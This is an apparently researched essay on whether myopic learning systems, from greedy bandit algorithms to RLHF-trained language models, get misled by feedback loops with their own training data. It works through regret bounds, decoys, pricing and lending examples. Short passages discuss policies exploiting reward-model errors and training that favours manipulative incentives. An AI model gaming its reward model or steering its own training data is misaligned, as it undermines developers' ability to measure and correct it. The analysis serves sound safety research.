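# Can learners that ignore their effect on future training data be systematically misled?

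## Myopic learners, the data they create, and what it means to be misled

A machine-learning system adjusts itself to fit data. In the textbook case, the data exist before the system does and don't depend on its outputs. Labelled photographs, for example, stay the same whatever the system guesses about them. But the outputs of many systems in use affect the data they learn from next. A video site's recommender is trained on what people watched after it recommended videos to them. A hospital that uses a model to help choose treatments may later train that model on how the patients fared.

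A *myopic learner* picks each output for its immediate result and ignores how that output changes the data it will later learn from. Some safety researchers favour such learners because a learner that gains nothing by steering its future data has no incentive to manipulate the people who supply it. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) notes that a behaviour can occur incidentally even when nothing rewards it. A myopic learner changes its future data without aiming to, and then learns from that data as if its outputs had not affected it.

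### The loop

The process has four steps. First, a model acts, for instance by recommending a film. Second, the action determines what can be observed. The site can record whether the viewer liked that film, but not whether they would have liked the others. Third, the observation becomes training data. Fourth, engineers or an automatic pipeline update the model on those data, and the updated model acts again.

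Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a fast commercial version in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor with a built-in coding model, Composer. Cursor serves the current model to programmers, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from their interactions with it, converts the programmers' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed keeps the data *on-policy*, meaning that it was generated by the same version of the model that is being trained, or nearly the same one. In a post on an earlier autocomplete model, Cursor called this approach unusual and said that most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

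The second step of the loop covers two different effects. Sometimes an action only determines what the learner observes. A doctor who prescribes one drug learns nothing about the alternative, but doesn't change how well it works. In other cases the action changes the outcome itself, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of such feedback, describes both kinds, including loops in which a group of people supplies less data in each round until it disappears from the training set. A learner can undo a selection effect by trying the neglected option. It is harder to correct for an outcome that the learner's own prediction produced, because observing that outcome again seems to confirm the prediction.

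### Bandits, exploration and regret

The simplest formal model of the loop is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. In the setup from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023), a learner picks one of A actions in each of T rounds and receives a random reward whose average depends on the action. It sees only the reward of the action it picked, which is called partial feedback. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner also sees some information before it chooses, such as a patient's medical history.

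*Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best given current knowledge, and *exploration* means choosing an action partly to learn from it. The *greedy algorithm* only exploits. It fits a model to all past data and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. It is the standard formal version of a myopic learner. Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that "greedy" is the usual computer-science word for choosing the best option in the short term.

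*Regret* measures what a learner loses through ignorance. If f(a) is the average reward of action a, b is the best action and aₜ is the action in round t, then

regret = Σₜ [f(b) − f(aₜ)].

*Linear regret* grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round never shrinks to zero. A learner that eventually finds the best action has regret that grows more slowly.

The ε-greedy algorithm explores by picking an action at random with probability ε and acting greedily otherwise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected total loss from random picks over T rounds is at most εT, and each random pick improves the estimates used in the other rounds. Foster and Rakhlin choose ε to balance this loss against the better estimates. With A actions, they get regret of order A^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The average loss per round then shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3),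 so a thousand times as many rounds cut it about tenfold.

The *value of exploration* is the expected change in total reward from exploring, including any reward lost immediately. It can be negative. A doctor with one patient left to treat will have no later patients who could benefit from what a risky trial teaches. Similarly, a learner that would have found the best action anyway loses reward by experimenting and gains nothing in return.

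### How language models enter the loop

A *policy* is the rule that turns inputs into outputs. In a chatbot, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the input, and the whole reply usually counts as one output, or action. Developers first *pretrain* the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers (*supervised fine-tuning*). Preference training comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

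Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model has written. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), such that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns equal scores into a probability of one half and a large lead into near certainty. Reinforcement learning, that is, training by trial and reward, then adjusts the policy to earn high scores.

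The score stands in for a *true reward*, the human judgement that the reward model is meant to measure. A policy that maximises the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. When training pushes a policy so far towards the score that the true reward stops rising or falls, the result is *overoptimisation*. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises the average of

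r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves variety.

In their formula for the ideal solution, the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If a scoring mistake adds β to an answer's score, that answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and a mistake of 3β makes it about 20 times as likely. An answer that the original model would never give stays at probability zero whatever its score. The penalty is one kind of *anchoring*, which means keeping a fixed source, such as human data or the original model, in the training process to limit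 how far errors compound.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the ideal policy, plus a term that cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy's new answers generate no new training data.

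RLHF forms a full feedback loop only when developers collect new comparisons on the updated policy's answers and train again. Within a single run, the policy learns from scores on its own answers, but the reward model stays fixed after being fitted to answers from an earlier version. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions into 2026), Lambert counts five rounds of RLHF for Meta's Llama 2 and about a million on-policy preference pairs for the open model Tülu 3, and describes many rounds for today's leading models. Lambert also points out that each step of standard RLHF is a bandit problem, because the prompts come from a dataset and the model's reply does not determine the next prompt.

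### Three things called myopia

Writers on machine learning use "myopia" to describe an objective, a training process or a way of thinking, and a system can be myopic in one of these senses but not the others.

An objective is myopic if it counts only the present reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which amounts to multiplying all future rewards by zero. Demski's essay *IID vs Myopia* (2019) calls this "absolute" myopia and distinguishes it from episodic myopia, which counts everything within the current episode and nothing after it. The distinction matters for modern agents because reinforcement learning over a task of several hours rewards careful planning within the task but can still give no weight to what the finished task adds to next month's training set.

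A training process can itself be myopic, by giving no credit for effects on later data. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why ordinary supervised training has this property. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse and thereby make a later question much easier. The update after the first question weakens whatever produced the worse answer. The update after the later question strengthens whatever produced the correct answer, but gives no credit to the parts of the network that made the question easy. Demski adds that this kind of manipulation could survive by chance if the same parts produced both answers, but regards that as fragile.

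Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which training can favor behavior that the objective does not. An agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point now and takes a full point from the next round, so constant defection earns −½ per round and constant cooperation earns 0. The agents' objective ignored future rewards, and under plain training they almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer process that trained many agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. Cooperation often appeared, although the objective was the same.

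Another variant, with no outer process, produced a false belief. In three of five runs, an agent using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so most of the rounds in which it cooperated came after earlier cooperation and had high rewards for that reason. This made cooperation and defection look equally good, although defection always gave the higher immediate reward. The mistake happened to raise the agent's total reward, so a false belief need not lead to bad behaviour.

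A myopic learner can still think about the future. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on language models, observes that a model predicting the next move in a recorded chess game benefits from considering replies several moves ahead, even though its training scores it on predicting the next token. Farquhar and colleagues likewise note that agents with a myopic objective can still behave sensibly over long periods. A chess program that searches twenty moves ahead is still a myopic learner if nothing in its objective or training accounts for how its current games change its future training data.

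### When ignoring consequences does no harm

Pretraining on human text is myopic in this way, but the model can safely ignore its influence on the data because the text already exists and its outputs don't change it. If it guesses the end of a sentence badly, its score gets worse, and the next document comes from the same human sources as before. The model can still learn falsehoods that people wrote, but its own outputs did not put them in the data.

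This protection disappears once the model writes the text itself. If a model overuses a phrase, the text it writes will too, so the habit counts as correct when the model trains on that text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says it is unclear what a model that predicts itself should output. Almost any consistent habit would make such a model's predictions correct.

When a model trains on generated text, the feedback loop does more harm than the text's artificial origin. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the two. A language model updated its weights after every chunk of generated text. In one condition, the changing model wrote each new chunk; in the other, a frozen copy of the original model wrote them all. Using the frozen copy removed 98.3% of the damage in a model with 125 million parameters and 98.8% in one with 760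 million. The model trained on the frozen copy's text moved further from its starting weights, so the amount of change cannot explain the harm. The models were small and the comparison used six books, but the design isolates the loop unusually well.

### What counts as being misled

A learner is *systematically misled* if more data from the same loop does not remove an error in its beliefs or behaviour. This can happen without a deceiver, even when every observation is true.

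Ordinary sampling error, by contrast, shrinks as data accumulates. An average over n independent observations typically misses the truth by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so four times the data halves the error. This holds only for things the learner keeps observing. If a run of bad luck leads the learner to stop trying an action, the error can last, because the learner's own choices no longer produce data that would correct it. Data from outside the loop, such as a deliberate trial of the neglected action, could still correct it.

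Not every harmful feedback effect counts as misleading the learner, either. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that rated people with asthma as being at lower risk from pneumonia, when they had fared well because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relaxed their care on the model's advice, patients would be harmed, but the worse outcomes would appear in the next batch of records and expose the error. Four other patterns are more durable.

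*Getting stuck on an inferior action.* The learner stops choosing the best action and so receives no data that could revise its low estimate of that action's value. One unlucky trial can cause this in a greedy algorithm. A learner with a *misspecified model*, one that cannot represent the truth under any setting of its parameters, can get stuck even without bad luck. Escape is hardest when there is a *decoy*, a false hypothesis about the rewards whose top-ranked action is worse than the best one but yields exactly the reward the hypothesis predicts. Each reward from that action then counts as evidence for the false hypothesis.

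A learner can *drift away from its starting behaviour* without necessarily settling anywhere. Each update changes its behaviour a little, the changed behaviour produces the next training data, and repeating this process can increase the error. One version is *model collapse*, which *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) describes as later models getting worse because they are trained on the outputs of earlier ones. A policy trained to maximise the score from a flawed reward model can also drift, and its score may keep rising as it does.

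*Settling on a self-fulfilling prediction.* A video site predicts that people will watch a certain video for a long time, displays it prominently, and records long watch times. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses this example to illustrate *performative prediction*, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. A model is a *stable point* if retraining it on such data leaves it unchanged. Its forecasts can be accurate even though a better video, which would have done at least as well in the same place, goes unseen. Demski points out in *IID vs Myopia* that an absolutely myopic objective does not prevent this, because a self-fulfilling prediction is rewarded immediately.

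In *Partial Agency*, Demski mentions the classic case of a patient trader who "money-pumps" an impatient one by offering a series of exchanges that each look good at the time but together leave the impatient trader poorer. Someone who knows a learner's update rule can exploit it in a similar way. Suppose a shop's software lowers a regular customer's price after each refusal, and the customer knows this. The customer turns down several offers that were worth accepting, then buys at a lower price. The software has recorded real refusals and fitted them correctly, and more sales to the same customer will only confirm the low price.

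## Proofs about greedy learners whose model can represent the truth

A myopic learner is most likely to succeed when its model can represent the truth, because then it can only lack data. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied this case since the 1970s. They have proved that a greedy algorithm can stay with an inferior action forever in some problems and finds the best action on its own in others. A recent theorem gives the exact condition that distinguishes these two kinds of problem within a large class.

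### Free information

Exploration buys information, so it helps to know first what information is worth when it costs nothing. Suppose a learner must choose one action. The reward U(a) from action a is uncertain, and E denotes an average under the learner's own beliefs. If the learner chooses at once, it can expect maxₐ E[U(a)]. If it first looks at some evidence I, such as a test result, it can fit the action to the evidence, and on average this is never worse:

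E[maxₐ E[U(a) | I]] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)].

For the proof, let a₀ be the action that looks best before the evidence arrives. Whatever the evidence is, the learner can still take a₀, so its best option is then worth at least E[U(a₀) | I]. The average of E[U(a₀) | I] over all possible results is E[U(a₀)], which is the right-hand side. Looking is strictly better if there is some chance that the evidence will make another action preferable.

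The theorem is usually named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to an earlier unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a neglected forerunner that Hosiasson published in 1931. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) notes that the result is also a simple case of a theorem by David Blackwell.

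According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), Good's theorem requires that the state of the world not depend on the chosen action, that the learner plan consistently over time, and that its prior be a proper probability distribution. The first condition can fail in games, where other players respond, and extra information can then lower expected reward. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". The theorem also concerns average results under the learner's own beliefs, so if those beliefs rule out the truth, evidence can make the learner's actual results worse.

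### When a trial pays for itself

In a bandit problem, learning about one arm usually means giving up a round on another. Suppose a safe arm is known to give an average reward of 0.55. A risky arm gives 1 or 0, and the learner considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, so it expects 0.5. A greedy learner chooses the safe arm, which reveals nothing about the risky one, so it makes the same choice in every later round.

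One trial of the risky arm costs 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 in expected reward. By the standard rule for updating a uniform prior, a success raises the expected success rate to 2/3 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. After a failure the learner returns to the safe arm and has lost only the cost of the trial. After a success, which has probability one half, it can switch to the risky arm and expect 0.667 − 0.55 ≈ 0.117 more per round. The trial therefore adds about 0.058 to the expected reward of each later round, and with n later rounds

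value of exploration ≈ 0.058n − 0.05.

The value is −0.05 with no later rounds, slightly positive with one, and about 5.8 with a hundred. A learner that ignores later rounds gets the sign wrong whenever there is at least one.

This greedy learner has had no bad luck, and its estimate of 0.5 is reasonable given what it knows. Yet the risky arm has a 45% chance of being better. Averaged over the possible success rates, a learner that never tries the risky arm loses about 0.101 in reward per round compared with always taking the best arm. Trying the risky arm once recovers more than half of that loss.

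### How bad luck becomes permanent

Many greedy algorithms have no prior and only compare average rewards. If such an algorithm starts with one sample from each of two arms, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability that the better arm fails and the worse arm succeeds is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The better arm's average is then zero. The worse arm's average stays above zero however often it later fails, because its record includes a success, so the algorithm never tries the better arm again.

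Each round on the worse arm lowers the expected reward by 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, these cases alone add 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200 to the expected regret. The total is at least that, since other sequences of results can also leave the algorithm on the worse arm permanently.

A learner could instead try each arm 500 times and then commit to the one with the higher average. Its expected loss during the trials is 50, and the roughly 0.07% chance that it then picks the wrong arm adds less than 1. Exploration therefore cuts the total expected loss from at least 200 to about 51, even though this learner wastes many of its trials.

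The number 500 suits this horizon and this gap between the arms, but no fixed number suits every problem. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that any exploration schedule of fixed length, followed by greedy choices, has linear regret on some bandit problem. The proof extends the two-sample argument. With some positive probability, the best arm fails in all its exploration trials while an inferior arm succeeds in all of its own, and this probability does not shrink as the number of later rounds grows.

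With many initial samples, though, this kind of failure becomes extremely rare. If the better arm succeeds 60% of the time, the probability that it fails 100 times in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁰. An argument that relied on such events would give no practical reason to worry.

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, found a much more likely route to the same trap. Let N₀ be the number of initial samples of each arm and Δ the difference between the two success rates. Provided that neither rate is close to 0 or 1, the probability that the greedy algorithm never chooses the better arm after the initial samples is at least of order

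(1/√N₀) · e^(−C·N₀Δ²),

where C is a constant. When Δ is below about 1/√N₀, the initial samples cannot reliably tell the arms apart, the exponential factor stays near a constant, and the bound falls only as 1/√N₀. A hundred times as many samples then reduce it tenfold. When the arms differ more clearly than that, extra samples make this kind of failure exponentially less likely.

The proof sets two thresholds below the worse arm's true success rate, at distances of order 1/√N₀. If the better arm's initial average falls below the lower threshold and the worse arm's running average never drops below the upper one, the worse arm has the higher average in every round. When Δ is small, the better arm's initial average falls that low through sampling error with a probability that does not depend on N₀. The worse arm's average stays above the upper threshold forever with probability at least proportional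 to the threshold's distance from the true rate, which gives the factor 1/√N₀. The two events involve different arms' rewards, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

The loss in such close cases is modest. If Δ is about 1/√N₀, multiplying it by the failure probability gives an expected loss per round of order 1/N₀. This loss does not shrink in later rounds, but it is small when the initial dataset is large.

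A learner with a correct prior can get stuck too. Suppose the two success rates are drawn from a distribution the learner knows, and the learner always takes the arm with the higher expected reward given the data so far. If arm 1's expected reward starts 0.1 higher than arm 2's, Banihashem and colleagues' theorem implies that the learner has at least a 0.1 probability of never trying arm 2.

Let Z be the expected advantage of arm 1, given everything seen so far. Z is a *martingale*, which means that the learner's forecast of its next value always equals its current value. Let T be the round when the learner first chooses arm 2, or the last round if it never does. The average of Z at T is still 0.1. Z is zero or negative at T if the learner has switched, and at most 1 otherwise, so the learner must fail to switch with probability at least 0.1. In those cases it has no data on arm 2, which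 may well be the better arm. If the prior gives arm 2 a real chance of being much better whatever arm 1's rate is, expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

This bound can be far too low. In the example with the safe arm, the initial advantage was only 0.05, yet the greedy learner was certain never to try the alternative.

### Customers who learn from each other

Banihashem and colleagues meant their model to describe people as well as algorithms. Customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review, choose one of two products and review it. Each customer buys only once and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers. If they all pick the product with the higher average rating, together they behave exactly like a greedy algorithm.

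Real customers may be hopeful or cautious, so the researchers allowed each to value a product anywhere within

average rating ± √(η/n),

where n is the number of reviews and η measures how far people stray from the plain average. Whatever mixture of attitudes the customers have, they all miss the better product with probability at least e^(−O(η)), as long as there are enough initial reviews. Uniform pessimism does not help, and its failure bound has the same 1/√N₀ form as the greedy algorithm's.

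Optimism does help, because an optimist gives extra credit to a product with few reviews and so tries it. If everyone uses the upper end of the range, the part of the regret that grows with the number of customers shrinks exponentially in η. Standard exploring algorithms such as UCB1 amount to extreme optimism, with η growing like the logarithm of the number of rounds, and their regret grows only logarithmically. Even a small fraction q of optimists eventually supplies enough reviews of the better product for everyone else to recognise it. The regret from this learning phase is about 1/q times what it would be if everyone were an optimist, but it does not keep growing with the number of customers unless η does.

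People may explore enough for their own purposes that others can learn from the results. For example, someone using an AI image generator may try several prompts before settling on one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a model in which each user makes m decisions in a row. Users plan these decisions optimally, so they explore when this helps them within their own episode. They may care about the sum of their results, the best one, the worst one or many other combinations. Using an option carries a small penalty, and users can skip a turn.

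The failure persists for every fixed m. With positive probability, the community tries the better option only a few times and then drops it, so regret is again linear. For example, suppose people start with a uniform prior over the better option's success rate, each user makes five decisions, and the option fails in its first five trials. Four successes in a row would then raise its estimated rate only to 5/11, below the initial 1/2. If the rival option's estimate started above 1/2 and has stayed there, no single user has enough decisions to benefit from trying the better option again.

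The proven lower bound on the failure probability falls exponentially with m, but nobody yet knows whether the actual probability does too. The small cost also matters. Suppose users care only about their best result, there are no costs, and users cannot skip. A user whose first attempt succeeds has nothing more to gain, so they may make their remaining choices at random. The community learns which option is better from this accidental exploration.

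### Decoys

In many problems, unlike those covered so far, trying one arm teaches the learner something about the others. For example, a shop that sees how many people buy at $10 can infer something about sales at $11. Even a lot of this structure may not keep a greedy algorithm from getting stuck.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when it does. In their basic setting there are K arms and a finite list F of candidate reward functions. Each candidate assigns an average reward to every arm. The true function f* is on the list, but the learner does not know which one it is. The greedy algorithm picks the candidate f with the smallest sum of squared errors on the data so far,

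Σₛ (f(aₛ) − rₛ)²,

where aₛ and rₛ are the arm and reward in round s, and then plays the arm that this candidate ranks highest.

A decoy, in their definition, is a candidate f′ with a favourite arm a′ such that

f′(a′) = f*(a′) < f*(a*),

where a* is the arm that is really best.

The simplest case, adapted from a conference poster by Slivkins and colleagues, has two arms and two candidates for their average rewards, (2, 1) and (2, 3). If (2, 3) is true, then (2, 1) is a decoy. A learner that believes (2, 1) plays arm 1, which gives 2 under both candidates, so it never discovers that arm 2 gives 3. If (2, 1) is true, there is no decoy, because a learner that wrongly believes (2, 3) will play arm 2, receive about 1 instead of 3 and correct itself. Success can therefore depend on which candidate is true, even when the list of candidates is the same.

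A problem without decoys is *self-identifiable*, meaning that knowing the average reward of any inferior arm is enough to rule that arm out as the best. For example, suppose the candidates for the three arms' average rewards are (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (7, 6, 5), and the truth is (2, 1, 3). Once the learner knows that arm 1's average reward is 2, it still cannot tell which of the first two candidates is correct. But arm 1 is not the best arm under either, so the learner tries another arm.

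The central theorem covers every problem of this kind. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t),

where T₀ is the number of initial rounds with data from elsewhere, and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the true function and any other candidate on any arm. If there is a decoy, and the algorithm starts with one sample of each arm, then with some positive probability p it plays the decoy's favourite arm in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

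(t − T₀) · p · [f*(a*) − f*(a′)],

which is linear.

To prove the positive half, suppose the algorithm keeps playing an inferior arm. After enough plays, the arm's average observed reward is within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any candidate that is wrong about this arm is wrong by at least Γ, and Slivkins and colleagues show that such a candidate then fits the data worse than the true function. The fitted candidate must therefore be right about this arm. By self-identifiability, every candidate that is right about this arm ranks some other arm higher, so the algorithm cannot play this arm again.

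The proof of the negative half relies on two chance events. First, the initial samples of every arm except the one that is best under the decoy must be close to the decoy's false predictions. Second, the average reward of that best arm must stay close to its true value in every later round. If both happen, the decoy fits the data better than any other candidate at every step. The events are independent and each has positive probability, so they occur together with positive probability.

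That probability may be tiny. The proven lower bound is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), with Γ now measured from the decoy. With ten arms and a gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, and if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The theorem therefore shows that failure is possible but not how often to expect it. The real frequency can be far higher. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, a candidate with rates 0.3 and 0.5 is a decoy, and the algorithm gets stuck at least a fifth of the time.

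Slivkins and colleagues also show that the greedy algorithm's success in self-identifiable problems is due mostly to the problems themselves. In such a problem, any algorithm has sublinear regret if it stops playing an arm once the data have established the arm's average reward and shown that the arm cannot be the best.

Most familiar structures do contain decoys. Suppose a shop makes two design choices for a web page, each coded +1 or −1, and the true reward is 0.8 times the first choice plus 0.2 times the second. The best page is (+1, +1), which earns 1.0. A learner that believes the false weights 0.4 and −0.2 would instead choose (+1, −1) and predict a reward of 0.6, which is exactly what that page earns (0.8 − 0.2). The false weights have the wrong sign for the second choice and are too low for the first, but on this page the two errors cancel. The same construction produces decoys for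 almost all linear bandit problems of this kind. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys just as widely when rewards follow a polynomial curve, and in *Lipschitz* bandits, where the learner knows only that similar actions earn similar rewards.

The proof of the complete result covers finite lists of candidates. For infinite lists there is a partial result, which leaves a gap between the problems where success is proven and those where failure is proven. The finite result also extends to problems with richer feedback, including reinforcement learning over episodes. In these problems, a decoy has to match everything the learner observes, not only the reward, while the learner follows the policy that would be best if the decoy were true. Additional measurements can therefore eliminate decoys without any exploration, if they reveal a difference that the reward does not.

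### Prices that teach the seller nothing

Economists studied the problem decades earlier through the example of a seller who doesn't know how demand responds to price. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) traces the connection with bandits to Michael Rothschild in 1974. Each price is an arm, and its unknown average reward is the expected revenue. Rothschild asked whether a seller who prices optimally over an unlimited future, but values later income less than present income, must eventually learn what demand is like. The seller need not, because at some point another experiment may cost more today than its discounted benefits are worth, and the seller then stops experimenting without having learned demand. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. McLennan later showed that it can happen even when the seller can charge any price in a continuous range and has only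 two demand curves to tell apart.

A seller who stops for this reason has made no mistake by their own standards, because the policy gives the best results on average over all the markets the seller thought possible. But each seller faces only one market, as the 2012 paper points out, and may lose money in it forever.

A myopic seller can be stuck at the wrong price from the first day. Suppose the seller knows that half of all customers buy at $10. Under hypothesis A, each extra dollar on the price loses 3% of all customers, and under hypothesis B it loses 7%. The best price is about $13.33 if A is true and $8.57 if B is. A seller who considers the two equally likely expects each extra dollar to lose 5%, which makes $10 exactly the best price to charge. Half the customers then buy, as both hypotheses predict, so the sales data never shift the odds and the seller keeps charging $10. If A is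 true, it earns about 33 cents less per customer than it could, and if B is true, about 14 cents less.

The averaging seller is stuck at a price that is wrong under both hypotheses. A seller who instead acted on whichever hypothesis fitted better would charge $13.33 or $8.57. The hypotheses predict different sales at each of these prices, so this seller would soon learn which was right. In the terms of Slivkins and colleagues, neither hypothesis is a decoy for the other.

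Lai and Robbins proved in 1982 that a greedy learner that fits a line to past data can get stuck in a control problem, where it repeatedly sets an input to steer a system with an unknown linear response. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, and separately den Boer and Zwart, later showed that similar failures can occur in pricing. According to Banihashem and colleagues, these results cover learners that start with only one or two samples, and show only that the probability of failure is above zero.

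*An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) simulates this process in an electricity market. The myopic prices quickly settled at a value that was, on average, substantially different from the best price. Once the price stopped changing, new data could no longer correct the estimated response to price, and regret grew in proportion to time. When random perturbations were added to the prices, the estimates approached the true values.

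*Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) studies an online retailer that bids for ad clicks and must learn how the number of clicks depends on the bid. If its plan sets the bid to zero, the retailer gets no clicks and so learns nothing about them. A single positive bid is enough to restart learning, whereas a stuck seller has to keep moving its price away from the one that looks best.

### Decisions with one-sided feedback

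A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. In both cases, the system gets labels only for the people it accepts. Rejection is like the safe arm in the earlier example, since its immediate result is known and the system learns nothing from it.

As a result, if a bank wrongly accepts a group of applicants, their defaults enter the data and correct the model, but if it wrongly rejects a group, it never gets the repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

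Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved this for standard linear and logistic models. In their construction, a tenth of cases belong to a group that shares no features with the rest, so the other cases don't help the learner judge it. The group's true value is a small amount τ above the acceptance cutoff. The greedy learner starts with labelled examples from every group and refits its model as new labels arrive. If τ is at most 1/√n, where n is the number of initial examples from the small group, the first estimate puts the group below the cutoff with constant probability. The learner then rejects everyone in the group, and its loss grows linearly with time.

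Suppose individual outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 1, the bank has 25 past loans from the group, and the group's true average is 0.2 above the cutoff. The average of 25 outcomes has a standard error of 0.2, so the estimate falls below the cutoff about 16% of the time. When that happens, the bank rejects later applicants from the group and loses an average of 0.2 on each. Its model may still predict repayment very well for the borrowers it accepts, so its records don't show the problem.

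Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to add an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate and accept anyone whose total clears the cutoff. Groups with few past examples get a larger allowance, which shrinks as their outcomes arrive. This method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the average loss down to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that accepts everybody for an initial period, trains once and then stops learning needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds by their analysis, while the greedy learner may never reach an average loss of ε.

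An older approach, called *apple tasting* because one can judge an apple only by biting into it, randomly accepts some cases it would otherwise reject, and does so less often over time. But Jiang and colleagues cite a spam-filtering study by Sculley in which a simple greedy strategy did better.

### Where greedy learners do well

In most of these failures, the learner's choices stop varying. When something outside the learner keeps them varied, a greedy algorithm can collect the data it needs without being designed to.

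The best-studied source of variety is context. Suppose a hospital chooses among treatments, and the expected result of each is a weighted sum of d features that describe the patient and the treatment together. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone. Patients' features differ, so even a fixed rule for assigning treatments produces varied data. If the data include d feature combinations, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, their average results determine all d weights, and the hospital can work out the best treatment for each patient. Slivkins and colleagues prove that such problems are self-identifiable if each treatment's features vary, even very slightly, in every direction and independently of the other treatments' features.

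Learning is slow, however, when the variation is small. In earlier work that Slivkins and colleagues cite, the features contain random noise of size σ. The greedy algorithm's regret is then at most of order √T/σ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the noise doubles the bound.

Varied contexts must also give the learner information about the weights it has wrong. Slivkins and colleagues construct a counterexample in which one action's reward depends on a feature that no other action shares. A learner with the wrong weight for that feature avoids the action, and the other actions' contexts carry no information about the weight, however much they vary. Varied contexts are not enough in Lipschitz problems either, because each observation reveals little about distant cases. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) calls the helpful effect of context "passive exploration" and notes that existing guarantees cover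 linear rewards in stable environments with a wide range of contexts. Passive exploration may fail when the environment changes over time.

Normal business operations can create the variation a greedy learner needs. *Learning to bid and bundle* cites work by den Boer and Zwart on a seller with limited stock and repeated selling seasons. The best price changes with the remaining stock, and a slightly modified greedy policy learns demand from these changes. In the setting that *Learning to bid and bundle* itself studies, the advertising bid switches on and off with stock and time, which keeps producing informative clicks. Compared against a strong baseline, the greedy plan performed best until it stopped bidding.

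Having a very large number of good options also helps a greedy algorithm. The algorithm may abandon an excellent arm after an unlucky start, but it loses little if many other arms are almost as good and it settles on one of them. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs of sublinear regret for cases such as a bandit with far more than √T arms whose average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

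Even when its regret is linear, a greedy algorithm may be the better choice over a limited number of rounds. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) explains that exploring algorithms lose reward to their trials throughout, whereas a greedy one suffers large losses only when it gets stuck. In the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, misleading first samples reduce the greedy algorithm's average reward by 0.02 per round. The learner that tried each arm 500 times lost a total of 50 to its trials. The greedy algorithm's average loss from misleading first samples takes 2,500 rounds to reach that total.

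## Proofs about learners whose model of the world is wrong

A learner with a misspecified model considers only wrong explanations, unlike the learners in the proofs so far. More data can lead it to the least inaccurate explanation, but which explanation is least inaccurate may depend on the learner's actions. Economists have worked out several cases exactly. A myopic learner does better in some of them than one that plans its experiments carefully, but in others its attempts to correct a mistake make the mistake worse.

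### Berk's theorem

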